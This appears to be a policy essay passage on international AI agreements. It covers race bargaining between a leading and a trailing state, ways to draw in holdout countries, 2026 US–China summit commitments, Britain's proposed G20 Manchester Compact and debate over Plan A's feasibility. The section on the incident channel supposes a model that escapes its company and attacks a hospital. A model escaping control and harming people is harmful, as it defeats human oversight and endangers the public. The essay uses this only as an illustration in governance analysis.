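States with little AI matter to an agreement about frontier models because those with cheap electricity and lax rules could attract foreign data centres. Liberia and Panama have two of the world's largest merchant fleets for a similar reason, since foreign owners register ships there. CIGI's *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* proposes giving such states a reason to cooperate by sharing access to safe AI and the income it generates, and argues that markets and national policies won't do this by themselves.

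### Why the leader and the follower want a deal at different times

A state that is far ahead expects to win and sees little need for a deal. By the time its lead has shrunk enough to worry it, the state behind may think that it can win too, or at least get better terms by waiting.

Suppose two countries each value victory in an AI race at 1, and defeat or disaster at 0. Racing carries a 30% chance of a disaster that ruins both, and a deal would reduce this to 5%. If the race ends safely, the leader has an 80% chance of winning it, so racing is worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 to the leader. A deal that gives it a share x of future power is worth 0.95x, so it will accept any share above 59%. By the same reasoning, the follower will accept anything above 15%. The two can make a deal, but the leader would reject an equal split. If the leader's odds later fall to 55%, it will accept anything above 41%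 and the follower anything above 33%, so an equal split becomes possible.

The leader should therefore want to sign early, while it can still demand most of the power, and the follower should want to wait. Both risk the disaster happening before they reach an agreement.

In this example, some split is always better for both governments than racing, because a deal makes both safer. A deal can still fail if they disagree about the odds. If the leader thinks it has a 90% chance of winning and the follower puts its own chance at 50%, they will demand shares of at least 66% and 37%, which total more than 100%. They also have nothing to gain from a deal if neither believes the 30% risk is real, and little reason to sign if either expects the other to take a larger share later.

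Nuclear arms control followed roughly this pattern. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it proposed international control of atomic energy but wanted to keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and tested its own in 1949. The two countries did not cap their long-range missiles until 1972, when Soviet forces had roughly caught up. They survived the 26 years in between, but states racing to build AI may not have that much time.

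Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. The United States could, for example, require its companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research and development. He expects this to slow China too, because Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress. Starting alone avoids the problem of timing, but it gives China much of what it wants before it signs anything. The United States would therefore need to warn credibly, when it invites China, that it would speed up again if China refused.

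### Changing a reluctant state's choice

Suppose that joining is worth 3 points to a country with cheap electricity and no frontier developer, and that staying out is worth 5 because the country can then host work that members restrict. The table shows the effect of each method of widening membership when applied separately. All the numbers, here and in the table, are invented.

| Method | Effect on the country's choice | When it joins |
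|---|---|---|
| Critical mass | More restricted work looks for a new home, so staying out rises to 6 | It doesn't |
| Shared benefits | Access to AI and a share of its income add 3 to joining | At once, since 6 beats 5 |
| Trade restrictions | Staying out costs 6m, where m is the members' share of its trade | When members account for over a third of its trade |
| Security guarantee | Joining gains 4p, where p is the chance that the guarantor keeps its word | When it thinks the guarantee is more likely than not to hold |

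A critical mass of members can make staying out more attractive, but it is useful because it strengthens the other ways of getting states to join and stay, above all trade restrictions. If the United States and China were the founders, hardly any country could afford to lose both as trading partners. Scher and colleagues expect such a coalition to attract nearly every other state through influence, security, access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses and, where necessary, sanctions.

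That expectation is reasonable about who would eventually join but optimistic about what they would demand in return. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* points out that chip-making states, cloud providers and host governments would bargain over exemptions, technology, security guarantees and profits. Each would have the most bargaining power just before the agreement needed its help, so several might hold out for better terms even if they had always meant to join.

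The Montreal Protocol of 1987 combined a threat with a reward. Members could not import the ozone-destroying chemicals it covered from non-members, and later could not export to them. The protocol also restricted trade in products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country outside the treaty therefore lost customers and supplies as others joined. In 1990 the members agreed on a fund of $160 million to help developing countries comply, and promised another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol.

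This method suits advanced chips well, because few countries make them and every holdout with AI ambitions needs them. It works less well for AI services, because a customs officer can inspect a refrigerator, but the output of a forbidden model can cross a border looking like any other document. Chemical companies also found substitutes for most of what the protocol banned, whereas a halt on frontier AI would deny its members something that may have no substitute.

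Whether states stay depends partly on the form in which they receive benefits. Members can cut off a departing country's access to models that run in somebody else's data centre, but they cannot take back an algorithm. Plan A's open research would also reach non-members, which weakens one of the plan's own incentives. Nobody could take back what North Korea's scientists had learned, either. The country joined the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006.

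Security guarantees are most useful for states that fear a particular neighbour. South Korea gave up a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s under American pressure and kept relying on its alliance with the United States. Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in return for security assurances that the United States, Britain and Russia signed in 1994, but Russia later invaded it. A government that stopped developing military AI would want something closer to South Korea's alliance, with troops already in place, than to Ukraine's written assurances.

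### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Xi Jinping spent three days in Washington in September 2026 and met Trump again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The account of the September visit below draws on CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) and Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The account of the Shenzhen meeting draws on the Reuters report of Bessent's interview and Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

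| Subject | Whose account | Form |
|---|---|---|
| A channel for AI incidents | Both governments, September | Official announcements |
| Faster work on military crisis communications | Both governments, September | Official announcements |
| A bilateral dialogue on AI | United States, September | Official announcement |
| Use of the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" | White House, September | Official statement |
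| Human involvement in military decisions made with AI | Bessent, November | Television interview |
| A need for some "joint guardrails" | Trump, November | Remark without details |
| Keeping AI "always under human control" | China, November | China's account of the talks |

Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the Shenzhen talks contained the military agreement. In describing the agreement, Bessent first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes, then spoke only of "major" actions and operations. The difference would matter to an officer deciding whether a drone could choose its own target. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

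In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's written account of their meeting in Lima. The 2026 version covers more than that earlier commitment but is easier to deny.

Trump and Xi also remain far apart. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to stay under human control. They had disagreed in much the same way in September, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Xi's position may be sincere, but it is also convenient for a country that is behind, since a limit would bind the leading country first. China could show that it was sincere by offering to let inspectors into its data centres, but it made no such offer at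 either summit.

Competition continued during the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. García Herrero concluded from the September summit that neither country intended to slow down.

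The incident channel is still worth having. If a model escaped from an American company and attacked a Chinese hospital, a quick explanation might keep Beijing from treating the attack as deliberate. But the channel helps only if both governments answer it, and in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two governments could test the AI channel with a small incident before a serious one occurs. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

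### The Manchester Compact

Britain chairs the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027 and wants its members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" for AI. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, set out four principles on 30 November 2026, which Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
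- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the Miami summit. Leaders would then sign the compact at the Manchester summit on 27 and 28 November 2027 (Cabinet Office, *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit*, 2026), almost a year after Burnham's announcement. Kokotajlo's median forecast is that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, 13 months after the signing.

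None of the four principles limits what a developer may build. The first comes closest, but auditors can't check everything it covers. The second and third are more practical, and American companies have already promised some of the third under the White House Accord. The United States could therefore sign without changing much, which makes it more likely to sign but also makes its signature less valuable.

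Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, reports Chatham House's view that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on guardrails against loss of control, but needs the United States and China on board. American support looks difficult to secure. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*, reports that Washington planned to press members not to establish new AI oversight bodies. Because the G20 works by consensus, one member's refusal can block a common text. Britain could avoid this objection by leaving the checks to existing national institutes, but they would still need permission to enter companies in other countries.

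Politico, in an analysis summarised by the Greek news site Enikos (2026), compares Burnham's plan with the financial reforms that Gordon Brown sought when Britain last chaired the G20, after the crash of 2008. Burnham's plan would start with technical standards for advanced AI. The comparison makes the plan look more promising than it is, because the governments Brown brought together had just seen their banks fail. They also controlled the regulators that would carry out the reforms, whereas Taiwan and the Netherlands, which are crucial to the chip supply, are not G20 members (though the European Union is).

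Burnham is offering other countries the institute's expertise. ABC News puts the institute's budget at about eight times that of its American equivalent, which has roughly $10 million a year. But he is asking other countries to act before Britain does. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home. A British law would show other governments what the principles mean in practice, and it would remain in force if the summit failed.

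### A coalition that starts without either power

Under a different proposal, European governments would lead a coalition open to any state that accepted its limits. Members would not wait for the United States or China to act. They would agree in advance on how to respond if anyone, including a superpower, tried to build superintelligence, in order to deter such attempts.

Open membership distinguishes the coalition from an alliance against China. A superpower that changed its mind could join on the same terms as everyone else, and smaller states would not have to choose a side. The coalition might also give middle powers leverage, since it could withhold lithography machines, chip-making materials and memory if the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea were members. By contrast, the Manchester Compact seeks both superpowers' signatures but has not specified what would happen to a country that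 ignored its principles.

Members that used the deterrent would risk American retaliation. ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego, so the United States could block their export. Many of the likely members also rely on American troops and cloud computing. Like any cut in chip supplies, the deterrent would take effect slowly. If each member expected the others to give way, none would make the threat.

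The coalition is better suited to preparing an agreement than to imposing one. Its members could test inspection methods on their own data centres, pass matching laws and refuse to become regulatory havens. If the United States and China later wanted a deal, much of the world would already be following the coalition's rules.

### Three routes to a full agreement

In the staged version of Scher and colleagues' agreement, small steps can lead to larger ones, provided that each makes the next easier. A register of chips does this because inspectors will need it later, but a declaration of principles may not. The first stages still leave most of the danger in place, since developers outside them can continue. Scher and colleagues also warn that the longer governments wait, the more likely it becomes that AI will accelerate its own development, that chips will spread and that bottlenecks in the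 supply chain will ease, so a stage that takes five years might make the next one impossible to verify.

Early steps in CIGI's framework convention are also a foundation, in this case for later protocols. The time between a convention and its protocol's entry into force varies widely. Governments adopted a framework convention on the ozone layer in 1985, and the Montreal Protocol's binding limits entered into force four years later, in 1989. They adopted a framework convention on climate change in 1992, and the Kyoto Protocol entered into force 13 years later, in 2005. If leaders signed an AI convention in Manchester in 2027, binding limits would enter into force in 2031 at the pace of the ozone agreements, or in 2040 at the pace of the climate agreements.

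The third route is a rapid deal after a serious incident. In a March report on breaking the deadlock in AI governance, Chatham House (2026) suggests that quick progress may be possible only once the harm from inaction is too great to ignore. It cites the Chernobyl nuclear disaster, the financial crisis of 2007–08 and the WannaCry cyberattacks of 2017, all of which led to stronger rules or institutions.

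These precedents also show that international agreement can come slowly after a shock. Governments adopted a convention on giving early notice of nuclear accidents five months after Chernobyl, but did not adopt a general convention on nuclear safety until 1994. WannaCry mainly strengthened national authorities. A shock can also start a race, as the Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite did in 1957. An AI incident that revealed how powerful a rival's model was might frighten a government into building its own faster.

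Chatham House wants governments to draft crisis treaties now, even if only a crisis could produce a deal. Governments would leave enforcement, burden-sharing and limits on sovereignty until the treaties were ready to enter into force. Existing institutions could prepare without waiting for states to agree, for example by extending the Financial Stability Board's crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI.

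Having a draft ready would save months, but the postponed questions are the most likely to stop a deal. Presidents would have to settle them during an emergency, while each suspected the other of exploiting it. Governments could reduce this danger by drafting two or three versions of the difficult clauses in advance, so that leaders would only have to choose one.

### Technically possible, politically unlikely

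The essay *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that Plan A confuses a shared interest with a bargain that both sides would keep. Both countries may fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who keeps the lead, who sets the thresholds and who inspects military sites. The concessions that would attract China, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is least likely to make. Beijing would see an agreement that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment.

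Monitoring can reveal whether a country is keeping an agreement, but it doesn't give the country a reason to stay in it. This is a fair criticism of plans that concentrate on equipment, but an acceptable agreement could still exist. If both governments believed that a deal would make them much safer, they would have gains to divide, as in the example of the leader and the follower. The sceptic's case therefore depends heavily on whether both will come to believe this, and on whether either can make a promise that lasts.

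Lasting American commitments are hard to secure. A formal treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, and in 1999 the Senate rejected a treaty banning all nuclear tests by 51 votes to 48. A president can avoid the Senate with an executive agreement, but the next president can abandon it, as Trump did in 2018 with Obama's nuclear deal with Iran. Either way, Congress would have to provide money, and companies could challenge the laws that bound them.

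The essay reports that Plan A's own analysis gives the agreement roughly a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. An agreement signed in 2029 would face two American presidential elections in that time, and a 28% chance of withdrawal after each would alone produce that figure. China might change course too. Xi would be 86 by the end of the ten years, and nobody knows what a successor would want.

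There is a more basic doubt about China than the succession. Plan A's supporters expect the Communist Party to revise its position once it understands what superintelligence means. According to the essay, this mistakes a difference of interests for a lack of information. The Party sees technological self-reliance as essential to its security, and official policy combines support for international AI safety with a strong commitment to sovereignty. That policy is consistent with Xi's calls for human control, but it would also be consistent with refusing to admit any inspectors.

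Kokotajlo begins his reply with the odds that Plan A, or something like it, will happen. The plan's designers put them at 5% to 20%, while the essay reports a lower range of 3% to 15%, perhaps for a narrower version. Even if governments adopted the plan, Kokotajlo thinks there would be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but considers every alternative worse. On that view, even a small chance of success is a reason to work on the plan, unless the effort would do more good elsewhere.

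He also uses his comparison with the wartime alliance to argue that enemies can cooperate closely when they have to. The Soviet Union had been practically an ally of Nazi Germany before 1941, and it spied on America's atomic bomb project even while it was working with the United States. The example shows that states can cooperate without trusting each other. But Germany had invaded the Soviet Union and declared war on the United States, so neither government had to be persuaded that the danger was real. The partnership also broke down soon after Germany's defeat.

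The two sides agree on more of the first steps than their argument suggests. The essay recommends mutual notifications, limited access to declared civilian data centres, common tests for catastrophic capabilities, crisis hotlines and export-control relief in return for compliance. It would begin with narrow obligations that either country could reverse, with withdrawal periods and domestic laws that could survive a change of leader. Kokotajlo wants chip tracking, whistleblower protection, more expertise in government and American limits on research compute. Both sets of measures could begin without a grand bargain. The sceptic would let trust and institutions develop before asking for more, while Kokotajlo expects AI research to be fully automated before the next US president is inaugurated.
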